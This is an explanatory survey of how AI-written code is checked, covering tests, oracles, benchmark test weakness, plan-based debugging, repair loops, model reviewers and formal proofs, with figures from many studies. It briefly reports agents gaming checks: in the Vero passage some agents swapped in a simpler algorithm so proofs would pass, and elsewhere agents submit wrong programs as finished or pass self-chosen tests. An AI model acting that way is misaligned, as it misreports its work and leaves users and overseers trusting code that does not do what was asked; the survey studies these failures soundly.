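In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) roughly estimate how much harder it is for an agent to reproduce a result when it must write the method itself. In September 2026 they gave four agents 100 papers and asked them to reproduce one stated result from each. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reproduced 41% of the results when the paper came with code, data and trained models, and 12% when there was no code. The two groups contain different papers, so the 29-point difference isn't due to coding alone. The agent also failed on most papers whose code it could have run, which shows that much of the difficulty lies in choosing the right experiment and setting it up.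 The study left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of cost, so its results don't cover the strongest models of late 2026.

The most common mistake in these runs was implementing the method without checking any part of it against the numbers in the paper. This happened in 63 of the 400 runs, and 38 of those involved papers without code. The agents had time to check, since failed attempts used on average only 29% of their computing budget. In the successful runs that had to rebuild a method, the agents compared the rebuilt part with a figure from the paper before running the full experiment.

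## Finding the bug by testing

A test runs a program on an input and checks the output without using the plan. To expose an implementation bug, the test needs an input on which the program doesn't follow the plan, and a test oracle, which is a way to decide whether the output is right.

### Examples, reference programs and properties

The simplest oracle is a fixed example, an input stored with its correct output. An interval-merging program that omits the sort would pass any number of these tests if their intervals were already sorted by start. Examples with intervals in random order would soon expose the bug.

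There are usually few fixed examples, because somebody has to work out the answer to each one. Differential testing instead runs a second program on the same input and compares the outputs. The second program can be very slow, as long as it is simple enough to trust. To merge intervals without sorting, it could keep replacing any two that overlap with one that covers both, until none overlap. On [8,10], [1,3], [2,6] it returns [8,10], [1,6], while the faulty program returns only [8,10]. The comparison must ignore the order of the output intervals, or it would reject correct programs.

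A computer can compare a program's output with that of a reference program on thousands of random inputs. If the outputs differ, at least one of the programs is wrong, but the test doesn't show which. If both programs make the same mistake, such as wrongly treating touching intervals as separate, their outputs will match and the test will miss the bug.

Property-based testing runs a program on many generated inputs and checks properties that every correct output must have, so it needs no reference program. For merged intervals, two such properties are that no output intervals overlap and that every input interval lies inside an output interval. When the faulty program turns [8,10], [1,3], [2,6] into [8,10], the output has no overlaps but does not cover [1,3], so the test fails.

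Hypothesis, a Python library for property-based tests, draws 100 inputs by default and reduces any failing input to a smaller one that still fails (Naziri, Qin and colleagues, 2026, *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*). For the missing sort, the reduced input might be [1,1], [0,0].

Properties can be too weak to catch a bug. A program that returns a single interval from the smallest start to the largest end, here [1,10], satisfies both properties, although 7 lies in none of the input intervals. A third property, that the output covers nothing the inputs don't, would rule this program out. Naziri and colleagues give a similar example, in which a test checks only that a sorting function's output is in order, so a function that drops elements passes. A sample test in *Code2Bench* (2025) checks that reversing a text twice restores the original,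 which is also true of a function that returns the text unchanged. The sample also compares the output with that of a reference program, which would catch that function.

Language models can find useful properties to test. In October 2026, Naziri and colleagues reported on a coding agent that wrote property-based tests for ten established programs, including the database PostgreSQL and the compiler GCC. They filed 180 bug reports, of which 44 duplicated reports by other people. Maintainers had confirmed 65 of the other 136 and rejected 3. For 78% of the tests, the property came from the program's documentation. For newly generated code, properties could come from the problem statement.

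### How many tests are enough

If a bug shows on a share p of the inputs that a generator draws, the chance that n independent tests all miss it is

$$(1-p)^n$$

Hypothesis tests 100 inputs by default, so it would miss a bug that shows on 1% of inputs with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. With 500 inputs, that probability falls to 0.007. A 95% chance of catching the bug takes 299 inputs.

More tests don't help if the generator never produces an input that triggers the bug. For example, the integer overflow in binary search needs a list of about a billion elements, so no number of tests will trigger it if the generator stops at lists of 1,000. Tests also can't reveal a missing sort if every generated list is already in order.

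Large inputs can hide bugs too. Suppose the merging program sorts its intervals but uses `<` where it needs `<=`, so it fails only when intervals touch. About 13% of pairs touch when the endpoints are random whole numbers from 1 to 10, but only about one pair in 750,000 does when they go up to a million. *AutoCode* (2025), a system that writes contest problems and their tests, therefore combines an exhaustive set of small inputs, large random and extreme inputs meant to provoke overflows, and inputs that make slow algorithms exceed the time limit.

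One well-chosen input can expose bugs that many typical inputs miss. In *Accepted but Wrong*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied procedures that needed repair after documented changes to Python, Node.js and SQLite. They took the expected outputs from the old procedure running on the old version. They then assembled every possible repair from a set of code fragments and measured how many wrong repairs passed. With typical inputs, 41.0% of the wrong repairs passed. Adding one edge case, written from the release notes, cut this to 6.5%.

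The edge case helped less with the mistakes of the strongest model, GPT-5.6-luna. When models wrote whole programs, adding the edge case meant that the share of wrong programs that passed fell from 51.7% to 11.4% for GPT-OSS-20B, but only from 71.3% to 48.1% for GPT-5.6-luna, which wrote few wrong programs. These figures cover only wrong programs that ran without errors on typical inputs.

### Weak tests in benchmarks

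The 2023 study *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* made test quality a central concern in code benchmarks. HumanEval had an average of 9.6 tests per task, and the study's EvalPlus system raised this to 764.1. ChatGPT wrote about 30 inputs for each task, and EvalPlus generated more by making small changes to them, such as adding 1 to a number or repeating an element. A reference solution supplied the correct outputs. With the added tests, GPT-4's pass@1 fell from 88.4% to 76.2%, and ChatGPT's fell from 73.2% to 63.4%. Two open models that had scored no higher than ChatGPT on the original tests outscored it on the expanded set.

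In one of the errors that the new tests exposed, a program again lost the order of a sorted list. The task was to return the elements that two lists share, in sorted order. ChatGPT's program sorted them and then converted the result to a set, which doesn't preserve order. In Python's standard implementation, a small set of small positive integers usually comes out in order of their remainders after division by 8. The elements 2, 3 and 4 from an original test therefore stay in order, but 1, 6 and 8 from a new one come out as 8, 1, 6.

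The study also found that 18 of HumanEval's 164 reference solutions were faulty. One checks whether a date is valid, and includes these lines:

```python
if month in [4,6,9,11] and day < 1 or day > 30:
    return False
```

In Python, `and` has higher precedence than `or`, so the program rejects day 31 in every month, including 31 December. Parentheses around the two conditions on `day` would fix it. This looks like an implementation bug in the oracle, and none of the original tests exposed it. If the reference program has such a bug, differential testing will reject correct programs.

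Later contest benchmarks have the same weakness. In *OJBench* (2025), every model's score fell as the number of tests increased. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (Xie, Xie and colleagues, 2026) looked for faulty programs among 20,375 human submissions that the contest site AtCoder had accepted. OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-5.4, wrote up to 50 test inputs for each of 106 problems. It had the problem statement and one reference solution, but not the submissions. Its tests exposed 589 wrong programs (2.9%), and four other agents' findings raised the total to 906 (4.4%). Both figures are lower limits because the agents' tests can miss bugs too.

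Xie and colleagues used the outputs that eight accepted solutions agreed on as the expected outputs, but these were sometimes wrong. Codex's tests first flagged 729 programs. The researchers withdrew 125 of these flags, nearly all from a single problem, when a larger sample of accepted programs agreed with the flagged program. They removed another 15 because the outputs differed only in rounding.

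When the researchers reran AtCoder's own tests on programs that the site had previously rejected, the tests exposed 93.6% of the programs, more than any other tests did. Each agent's tests came within 1.7 percentage points of that rate. Random inputs, limited to the same number as the agents' tests, exposed 10.9 points fewer than the official tests.

The problem appears to be worse in repository benchmarks, although the available figures come only from tasks with weak tests. In SWE-bench, models try to fix reported issues in open-source Python projects, and each patch (a set of code changes) must pass tests from the developers' own fix. *UTBoost* (2025) found 36 tasks where these tests were insufficient. On the affected tasks, stronger tests showed that 170 of the 599 patches that had passed in the Lite version of the benchmark were wrong (28%), as were 92 of 584 in the Verified version (16%).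 The shares across all tasks would be lower.

*Probe to Generate* (2026) describes one such task, a change to the `escape()` function in the web framework Django. A complete fix must also change `urlize()`, which processes web addresses. The developers' tests check only the output of `escape()`, so a patch without the `urlize()` change passes.

*SWE-ABS* (2026) distinguishes tests that never run the relevant code from tests that run it but accept a wrong result. To find the second kind, it generates plausible wrong patches that pass the existing tests, then writes new tests that reject them. The new tests must also accept correct patches that differ from the developers' own.

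### Tests written by the coding model

New code often has no tests, so the model that wrote the program may also write the tests. It can make the same mistake in both. For example, if it wrongly treats touching intervals as separate both times, the test will expect [1,4], [4,5] to remain unchanged, and the program will pass.

An implementation bug needn't carry over into the tests in this way. A model that left out the sort may still be able to produce the correct output for a test, so tests it writes from the problem statement can expose the omission. The bug is more likely to carry over when the model derives the tests from the program. It can trace the faulty code on [8,10], [1,3], [2,6], get [8,10], and record that as the expected output. This could happen in Rahman and colleagues' pseudocode-based pipeline, because its test generator receives the finished program along with the problem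 and the pseudocode.

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how seeing faulty code affects the tests a model writes. They used five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and collected faulty programs that the models had written for short Python tasks. Tests that a model wrote from the task description alone caught 25% of the faults, compared with about 14% for tests it wrote after the faulty program in the same conversation. Asking the model to reason step by step before writing tests did not remove this disadvantage.

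Tests written from the description detected the faulty behaviour more often than tests written from the faulty code, even though they often triggered it less frequently. Coverage can't explain the difference, because both kinds of test ran more than 95% of the programs' lines on average. The most likely explanation is that seeing the faulty code led the models to write wrong expected outputs. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) likewise found that coverage is a poor predictor of whether tests written from buggy code will expose the bug.

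Even at the better rate, passing the tests is only weak evidence that a program is correct. Suppose 20% of a model's programs are wrong and its tests never reject a correct one. If the tests catch 14% of the wrong programs, 17.7% of those that pass are still wrong. If they catch 25%, 15.8% of those that pass are still wrong. Ordinary bugs should be easier to catch than the ones used to measure these rates, because for each task Konstantinou and colleagues chose the faulty program that failed the fewest of the benchmark's tests.

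Tests derived from faulty code can also make a bug harder to fix. In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) inserted faults into 145 past changes to the Python projects SciPy, Qiskit and pandas. They then had Claude Haiku 4.5 write tests for the changed lines. Depending on the project, 2.4% to 4.8% of the tests revealed the fault. Another 8% to 17% enforced the fault, passing on the faulty code and failing on the correct version. In one case, a reversed condition made a function's default call raise an error, and the generated test required that error.

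The procedure made such tests more likely, because the model revised each test until it passed on the faulty code or ran out of attempts. But existing test generators use a similar rule, so the risk is realistic. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) reports that a similarly low share of the tests that models wrote from buggy code, 2.98%, exposed the bug.

### When the test is wrong

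Model-written tests also reject correct programs. In *Nexus* (2025), GPT-4.1-nano wrote tests from task descriptions in seven benchmarks. Of its incorrect HumanEval tests, 89% had a wrong expected output and 11% had an invalid input. On the other benchmarks, wrong outputs accounted for about 80% or more of the incorrect tests. A model can propose an input without solving the problem, but it has to solve the problem for that input to give the correct output.

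On easy tasks, a failed test can be misleading. In *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation* (2025), programs that failed a model's own tests on HumanEval and MBPP were more often right than wrong. This can happen even with fairly good tests if most programs are correct. Suppose 90 of 100 programs are right, and 20% of the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones fail the tests. Then 18 right programs fail, but only 6 wrong ones do.

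Newer models still have this problem on more realistic tasks. In November 2026, Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, had four models write test suites from specifications for changes to real Python projects. They ran the suites on correct code by the projects' developers and on wrong programs by the same models:

| Model | Suites that passed the correct code | Suites that failed wrong programs |
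|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 56% | 13% |
| GLM-5.2 | 42% | 84% |
| Kimi K3 | 36% | 69% |
| GPT-5.6 | 30% | 51% |

The last column is imprecise because each model had written wrong programs for only 7 to 20 of the projects. But a test suite that rejects correct code about half the time is a poor oracle, no matter how many bugs it catches.

In a larger comparison, ten models reviewed pairs of programs, one right and one wrong, that the same model had written for the same request. The reviewers' tests distinguished the right program from the wrong one in only 2% to 13% of pairs. These were hard cases, since an agent had already submitted each wrong program as finished.

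### Do models miss their own mistakes?

In that comparison, the three GPT models accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong programs and 37% to 52% of other models' wrong programs. They also rejected fewer of their own correct programs, so they may accept code more readily when it resembles what they would write, rather than being unable to detect particular errors.

Models can also agree on a wrong answer. Xie and colleagues compared the outputs of many model-written programs with those of accepted human solutions on recent Codeforces problems. For 15 of 1,795 test inputs (under 1%), more of the model-written programs agreed on a wrong answer than gave the right one. In all 15 cases, a majority vote among models would have rejected correct programs.

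In their study of repairs, Chen and colleagues found no sign that models tend to choose test inputs that miss their own errors. A model's own inputs caught its wrong repairs at least as well as inputs from other models did. The inputs' success seemed to depend instead on how capable the model that wrote them was. This comparison covered only 21 tasks and four models. Unlike in the other experiments, the models supplied only inputs, and the old program supplied the expected outputs. Models' shared mistakes may therefore lie mainly in the expected outputs. If so, a model's test inputs are still worth using, as long as the results are checked against a reference program or a property.

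## Checking the code against its plan

A failed test shows that a program gives a wrong answer on some input, but not which line is at fault. The plan can help find it. Someone can work through the plan on the same input, write down the result of each step, and compare these results with the program's values. The fault is probably in the code for the first step where they differ.

### Working through the plan on an example

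*Planning-Driven Programming* (Lei, Chang and colleagues, 2025) turned this idea into a workflow for language models. The model writes a numbered plan and works through it by hand on each visible test, recording the result of every step. If the final result is wrong, the model revises the plan; otherwise, it rechecks the intermediate results for mistakes.

The model writes the program only after that. It adds print statements that show the values at each line, and the workflow runs the program on the visible tests. When a test fails, the model compares the printed values with the recorded ones, describes where they differ, and revises the code. Planning and coding can each take up to 12 rounds.

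Suppose the visible test for the merging exercise is [8,10], [1,3], [2,6]. The plan includes the sort, but the program leaves it out:

| Point in the program | Recorded from the plan | Printed by the program |
|---|---|---|
| Before the sweep | [1,3], [2,6], [8,10] | [8,10], [1,3], [2,6] |
| After one interval | [1,3] | [8,10] |
| After two intervals | [1,6] | [8,10] |
| After three intervals | [1,6], [8,10] | [8,10] |

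The lists already differ in the first row, before the sweep begins, and the only earlier step is the sort. Someone who saw only the last row might look for a fault in the sweep instead, because the intervals disappear there.

In one HumanEval exercise, the workflow caught a plan error and then an implementation bug. The program has to return the k largest numbers in a list, and for [-3, -4, 5] with k = 3 the visible test expects [-4, -3, 5]. GPT-3.5 planned to sort the list from largest to smallest and return the first k numbers. Working through this plan gave [5, -3, -4], so the model added a step to reverse the result, but it left that step out of the program. The last value the program printed was again [5, -3, -4], and the comparison led the model to add the reversal to the code.

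The comparison happens only after a visible test fails, so it can't find a bug that the visible tests miss. In one HumanEval task, which involves splitting a text into sentences, GPT-3.5's worked-through plan split the text at full stops, question marks and exclamation marks, but its program split only at full stops. The visible tests contained no question marks or exclamation marks, so the program passed them but failed the hidden tests.

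### How much the comparison helps

Lei and colleagues compared the workflow with LDB, an earlier debugger that also gives the model run-time values but has no recorded values to compare them with. These are the pass@1 results for the May 2024 version of GPT-4o:

| Benchmark | First program | LDB | Plan workflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 91.5% | 92.1% | 98.2% |
| HumanEval with extra tests | 81.7% | 81.7% | 84.8% |
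| LiveCodeBench | 45.7% | 54.3% | 59.3% |
| APPS | 41.7% | 53.2% | 62.6% |
| CodeContests | 28.0% | 29.3% | 34.7% |

The workflow uses many tokens, roughly 100,000 per LiveCodeBench problem. But on APPS and CodeContests, it also beat a method that used the same number of tokens to write new programs until one passed the visible tests.

Most of the improvement seems to come from running and repairing the code. With GPT-3.5, the full workflow raised the HumanEval score from 74.4% to 89.0%. With the full plan but no repairs, the score was only 79.9%. With the printed values and repairs but no plan, it was 86.0%, and adding a plan that the model hadn't worked through on examples left it unchanged. The worked-through plan therefore added three points, or about five problems. On MBPP, it added about three points of the total 8.6-point gain.

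### Debugging pseudocode before coding

Checking a plan with a program called a validator can be stricter than checking it with a few sample outputs. Stein, Hodel and colleagues (2025) used a validator in *Improved Generalized Planning with LLMs through Strategy Refinement and Reflection* to debug pseudocode before any code existed. Their models had to write Python programs that solve planning problems by finding a sequence of permitted actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. In one set of problems, trucks carry packages within cities and planes carry them between cities.

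Pseudocode can't run, so the model works through it on six small tasks and writes out the actions. The validator checks whether each action is possible and whether the sequence reaches the goal. If the validator finds an error, the model identifies the part of the pseudocode that caused it and rewrites that part, up to five times. The version that solves the most tasks then goes to the coding step.

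In one case, the pseudocode had a truck take a package to the airport and then loaded the package onto a plane without first unloading it from the truck. The validator rejected the loading step because the package was still in the truck, and the model added the missing unloading step. This fixed a plan error before it reached the code.

Stein and colleagues measured the contribution of this debugging by leaving it out. The figures are the average share of tasks solved over 17 sets of problems, with three runs on each:

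| Model | With pseudocode debugging | Without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60% | 49% |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 64% | 59% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 48% | 50% |

The benefit is less certain than GPT-4o's 11-point gain suggests. About two-thirds of that net gain came from two sets of problems on which it averaged 67% with the debugging and 0% without. Two lucky runs out of three could produce that difference. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the best overall result, 82%, but the researchers didn't test it without the debugging.

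The method can also lead a model to rewrite a correct plan. The validator checks only the model's actions, so a mistake the model made while following correct pseudocode can look like a mistake in the pseudocode.

### Repair loops

Many coding systems use a simpler loop with no written plan. They run the program, show the model the failure, and ask for a revision. This is easiest when the correct output is known, as it was for the sample inputs on which many of o3-mini's contest programs failed.

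Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, asked whether repairing a program is better than writing another from scratch, since each takes a call to the model. With the March 2023 version of GPT-4, the answer depended on how they split the calls between first programs and repairs. Writing ten programs and repairing each once solved 5% more APPS problems, in relative terms, than writing 20 from scratch, but writing two programs and repairing each ten times solved 3% fewer than writing 22 from scratch. Starting with more programs makes it more likely that one is nearly right.

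The weak point in repair was explaining the failure. When people rather than GPT-4 wrote the explanations, the share of repaired programs that passed rose from 33.3% to 52.6%. This may be why recorded values help, since they show the model where to look.

If there is no plan, a model can reconstruct one from the code. *NL-Debugging* (Zhang, Li et al., 2025) had models describe a faulty program in words, correct the description using failed tests, and write the program again. On Codeforces problems rated 1500, GPT-4o-mini solved 23% at first and 41% after up to five rounds, compared with 37% for the best method that worked on the code directly. Detailed prose worked better than pseudocode in 17 of 18 comparisons, perhaps because the pseudocode kept more of the faulty program's structure. But if the code leaves out a sort that the original plan included, the description will leave it out too,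 and the model has to work out from the failed test and the problem statement that a step is missing.

### Repairs that break something

Code repaired until it passes a test can still be wrong. Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, studied this on 449 issues from real Python projects, using tests that a model had generated from the issue descriptions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's first patch passed the generated test on 229 issues, but 50 of those patches (21.8%) failed the benchmark's own tests. The model then tried to repair its patches for the other 220 issues. Only 22 of the repaired patches passed the generated test, and 14 of those failed the benchmark's tests.

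One of these repairs concerned how Django's admin pages display JSON data. The generated test checked only one valid value, {"foo": "bar"}, which the revised code displayed correctly. But for data that can't be converted to JSON, the code showed an empty placeholder instead of the data.

One of the eight successfully repaired patches had already been correct, and the loop broke two other correct patches, so the net gain was five issues. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) warns against concluding from this study that repair guided by tests always makes code worse. The repaired patches had also failed at first, so they probably belonged to harder issues. Better tests didn't remove the problem entirely. When Claude could see the benchmark's tests for the issue, 5.8% of the patches that passed them still broke existing features.

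*ExecCritic* (2026) found that generated tests could help or harm repairs, depending on how good the tests were. In its system, one model writes a test without seeing the repair attempt, and the repairing model can't change the test. After training for these roles, the system solved 72.6% of SWE-bench Verified in September 2026, 11.4 points more than the original system without tests.

The best measurements for current agents come from November 2026. Cuadron and Gupta gave ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 280 series of 20 requests, each building on the code from the previous one. Without intervention, the agents finished an average of 51% of the series with every hidden test passing. In 23% to 43% of attempts, depending on the model, the agent's work on a later request made a previously passing test fail.

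The researchers then told the agent "verification failed" after each faulty request and allowed one repair. Completion rose to 59%, but the share of series in which a test that had passed later failed rose by 3 to 9 percentage points. An agent told only that something is wrong may change code that was right. For GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3, naming the failed tests once helped as much as about three rounds of "verification failed" alone.

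Passing a test that the agent chose itself is weak evidence that a patch is right. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) reports that when runs of the coding agent mini-SWE-agent first passed such a test, 25% to 34% had patches that failed the hidden tests. Few of those runs later reached a correct patch.

### What model reviewers catch

A reviewer can look for faults without running anything. Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *CR-Bench*, tested this on 174 real defects in open-source Python projects. They traced each defect back to the pull request (a proposed set of changes) that had introduced it, and had models review that request without knowing what was wrong. The models worked either in one pass or with further passes to look for missed bugs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged their comments:

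| Model | Method | Defects found | Comments that were wrong or irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | One pass | 27.0% | 16.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | Further passes | 32.8% | 33.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | One pass | 18.4% | 25.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | Further passes | 27.6% | 52.3% |

The published rates imply that GPT-5.2 wrote about 1,320 comments in one pass and found 47 of the defects. Further passes found ten more but raised the number of wrong or irrelevant comments from about 216 to 379. The judge considered most of the remaining comments useful suggestions about something other than the known defect.

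Model reviewers also reject correct code. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, correct and faulty versions of short programs and asked whether each version met its written requirement. The models often rejected correct versions, and more often when they were also asked to explain and fix any fault. Jin and Chen suggest running the original and the supposed fix on the same tests before accepting the model's verdict.

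Stronger models still often misjudge whether a program is correct, even when they can run tests. On Cuadron and Gupta's difficult pairs of right and wrong programs, Claude Opus 5.5 rejected only 7.8% of the right programs but accepted 77.0% of the wrong ones. GPT-6 Astra rejected 58.4% of the right programs and accepted 40.4% of the wrong ones, which is close to guessing. Review worked better in Miller's experiment on HumanEval+, but those tasks are short functions.

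None of these reviewers had a step-by-step plan for the code. A reviewer with a plan could check the code for each step in turn, which is easier than looking for anything that might be wrong. For example, comparing GPT-3.5's sentence-splitting program with its plan would show that the code ignores question marks.

### Wrong plans and vague plans

Comparing code with its plan cannot expose a mistake that both contain. Lei and colleagues read GPT-3.5's plans for HumanEval and judged 152 of the 164 correct. Of those, 146 led to correct programs, while no program written from a wrong plan passed. When a plan did not cover capital letters or negative numbers, the worked examples did not cover them either.

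Sample outputs can expose a wrong plan, but only in the cases they cover. One HumanEval task is to sort numbers by the sum of their digits. The description omits the rule that a minus sign applies to the first digit, which makes the digit sum of −12 equal to −1 + 2 = 1. GPT-4o's plan never produced the sample output, and the workflow stopped without writing a program. The plan would have passed if the sample had contained only positive numbers.

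A vague plan is hard to check because it doesn't specify what the code should contain. Missing conditions in the plan caused six of GPT-3.5's 18 failures on HumanEval, yet the researchers' counts imply that they rated at least three of those six plans correct. Vague plans also provide fewer values to compare. "Sort by start, then sweep" gives two lists to compare, one after the sort and one at the end. If the plan says only "merge the overlapping intervals", the only value to compare is the final output, so the check is the same as an ordinary test.

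## Proving that code meets a specification

Tests cover only the inputs that somebody tries. To cover every input, a programmer can write a formal specification, which is a mathematical statement of what the program must do, and have a computer check a proof that the program meets it. The specification usually has a precondition, which limits the inputs, and a postcondition, which states what must be true of the output. A property-based test checks the same kind of postcondition, but only on a sample of inputs.

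### Specifying a sort

The obvious postcondition for a sorting program is that the output is in order. As in a property-based test, that is too weak, since even a program that always returns an empty list meets it. The specification must also require the output to contain the same elements as the input, each the same number of times. Without the part about numbers, a program could turn [3, 1, 3] into [1, 3]. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, the specification is:

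```dafny
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
  ensures multiset(b) == multiset(a)
```

The word `ensures` marks a postcondition, `|b|` is the length of b, and a multiset records how often each element occurs. The specification has no precondition because any list of integers can be sorted.

This specification leaves out how to sort, so it isn't a plan. A proof that code meets it rules out wrong output, whether the fault would have come from the plan or the code. But a program that uses a slow method when the plan specified a fast one still meets the specification.

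### Where the proof fails when the sort is missing

A loop can run any number of times, so the proof needs a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and stays true after every pass. *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a binary search in Rust with bounds `lo` and `hi`. Its invariant is that everything before position `lo` is smaller than the target and everything from `hi` onwards is at least as large as the target. The list is sorted, so if the middle element is smaller than the target, everything before it is too. Moving `lo` just past the middle therefore keeps the invariant true.

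To prove that the loop ends, the program also includes a quantity that must shrink on every pass, here `hi - lo`. The faulty binary search that moves the lower bound only to the midpoint would fail this check, because `hi - lo` can stay at 1 forever.

For the interval-merging program, a useful invariant is that every interval processed so far lies inside one of the merged intervals. The sweep maintains this invariant only if each new interval starts no earlier than the last merged one, which sorting guarantees. If the code omits the sort, Dafny reports that it can't prove the loop maintains the invariant, even without a failing example such as [8,10] followed by [1,3].

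Dafny reports the error inside the loop, although the missing sort belongs above it. If the programmer puts the sweep in a separate method whose precondition is that the list is sorted, Dafny reports the error at the call to that method, where the sort should be. Splitting the program into methods that match the steps of its plan makes the fault easier to find.

A proof can fail even when the code is correct. With the sort restored, Dafny may still reject the program until the programmer adds a second invariant, that no remaining interval starts before the last merged one.

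Dafny and the Rust checker Verus pass most of the reasoning to an automatic solver, so the programmer mainly supplies invariants and hints. Lean requires explicit proof steps, and a small trusted program, the kernel, checks them. Ye, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *VERINA*, argue that Lean's approach suits language models because it shows them what remains to be proved, while a solver's failures are hard to diagnose.

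### Models that write proofs

Verina, a benchmark Ye and colleagues published in May 2025, has 189 short tasks in Lean. The best general model, OpenAI's o3, wrote correct code for 72.6% of them, correct specifications for 52.3% and successful proofs for 4.9%, with one attempt at each.

In September 2025, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, released 12,504 specifications for which a model must write both the code and the proof. They tested nine models on the tasks that passed their quality checks, leaving out a large set of Lean tasks with weaker specifications. Models had five attempts at most tasks and saw the checker's errors after each:

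| Language | Specifications | Tasks in main test | Best single model | Solved by at least one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 3,029 | 2,334 | 67.5% | 82.2% |
| Verus | 2,334 | 2,166 | 30.9% | 44.3% |
| Lean | 7,141 | 2,361 | 17.9% | 26.8% |

The paper's headline rates of 82%, 44% and 27% come from the last column, so no single model achieved them. Claude Opus 4.1 did best in Dafny and GPT-5 in the other two languages.

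VeriContest, from May 2026, has 1,006 contest problems in Rust. GPT-5.5 wrote correct code for 97.5% of them from the problem statement. Given the correct code and specification, it wrote an acceptable proof for 13.8%. When it had to write the specification, code and proof itself, it succeeded on 6.8%. These figures are for one attempt. On a sample of 200 problems, the share it proved rose from 10.5% on the first attempt to 48.5% after ten rounds of repair.

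Five months later, *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reported that Claude Opus 5.5 had proved all 1,325 theorems drawn from an earlier version of the benchmark, which had 1,007 problems. The researchers produced the theorems by translating the code and specifications into Lean. Agents could submit each proof up to 40 times, but no proof needed more than seven submissions. The researchers also tried the original Verus format on the 50 problems with the longest known proofs, and Opus 5.5 proved 49 within ten rounds. The model may have seen the published Verus proofs in training, but no Lean proofs of these theorems existed.

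Those agents received finished code. *Eureka* (Ganguly, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent in November 2026 on *AlgoVeri* (2026), a set of 77 classical algorithms. The agent had to write the programs as well as prove them correct, and it succeeded on all of them. On Verina, with the programs supplied, it proved 188 of the 189 theorems and showed that the last was false because its specification lacked a precondition. It used DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, an open model with no special training for these tasks. Unlike o3 in 2025, it could check its steps in Lean and restart from saved work, so better models account for only part of the rise from 4.9%.

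Whole repositories are harder. In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) had agents write the code and proofs for 43 software projects in August 2026. GPT-5.5, the best of the models, proved 87.3% of the individual specifications but completed only 27 projects within the 90-minute limit. Across all the agents, the highest failure rate was 47.1%, for specifications requiring the output to account for every relevant input (for example, that merged intervals cover every input interval). The study predates Opus 5.5 and the GPT-6 models, so its scores probably understate what agents can do now.

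In five of these runs, an agent replaced an algorithm that was hard to verify with a simpler, less efficient one. The new code met every specification because none of them covered speed.

### Specifications that are wrong or too weak

A proof moves the risk of misunderstanding from the code to the specification. If a model wrongly believes that touching intervals should stay separate, it can write that into the postcondition and then prove that its program satisfies it. Lahiri points out in *Intent Formalization* (2026) that only the user can ultimately judge whether a specification is correct.

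Models write faulty specifications fairly often. On VeriContest, GPT-5.5 wrote correct ones for only 57.2% of problems. Reviewers also had to correct 132 (13.1%) of the benchmark's own specifications, most of which a coding agent had drafted. One was for a problem in which a program must find how many burgers of each of two kinds would use up given numbers of tomato and cheese slices. The program should return two numbers, or an empty list if no combination works. The draft specification required only that a valid combination exist whenever the program returned two numbers, so a program that always returned an empty list would have met it.

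Specifications can be tested too. Xie and colleagues turned most of the postconditions into small programs and ran them on outputs known to be wrong. A complete postcondition would reject all of those outputs, so any postcondition that accepted one was incomplete. This test exposed 60 of the 132 faulty specifications.

Sometimes the specification is so weak that there is almost nothing to prove. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reproduced an earlier system that writes Dafny and translates it into Python. When the system used Claude Opus 4.7, Dafny accepted 99.1% of its HumanEval programs, but 94.7% of those had no postcondition. For those programs, Dafny checked properties such as termination, but not whether the answers were right. The example in the system's prompt also has no postcondition, which probably explains most of the omissions.

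Their own system requires a postcondition that refers to a separate specification, yet 11.5% of its fully verified Rust programs failed hidden tests on one benchmark, and 14.8% failed them on VeriContest problems. A weak specification can cause this. If a program is supposed to return the largest number in a list but the specification requires only a result of at least 0, a program that always returns 0 passes verification. Errors in the tests or in the translation from Dafny to Rust could also explain some of the failures.

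The specifications were worse than those failure rates suggest. Of the 1,316 VeriContest programs that passed both the proof and the tests, only 40.7% also passed the benchmark's checks on their specifications. In the other cases, the code was apparently right, but the proof guaranteed something different from what the problem required.

Bursuc and colleagues read a sample of successful solutions and judged about 9% of the specifications too weak and another 15% badly translated from another language. *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (2026) gives an extreme example of a weak specification, the assertion `len(intervals) >= 0`, which holds for any list whether or not the program is correct.

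Like tests, specifications are less reliable when a model derives them from faulty code. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) examined specifications that faulty programs satisfied. For all three models in the study, more than half of these specifications contained the program's mistake (82% for GPT-5.5), and the rest were too weak to rule it out.

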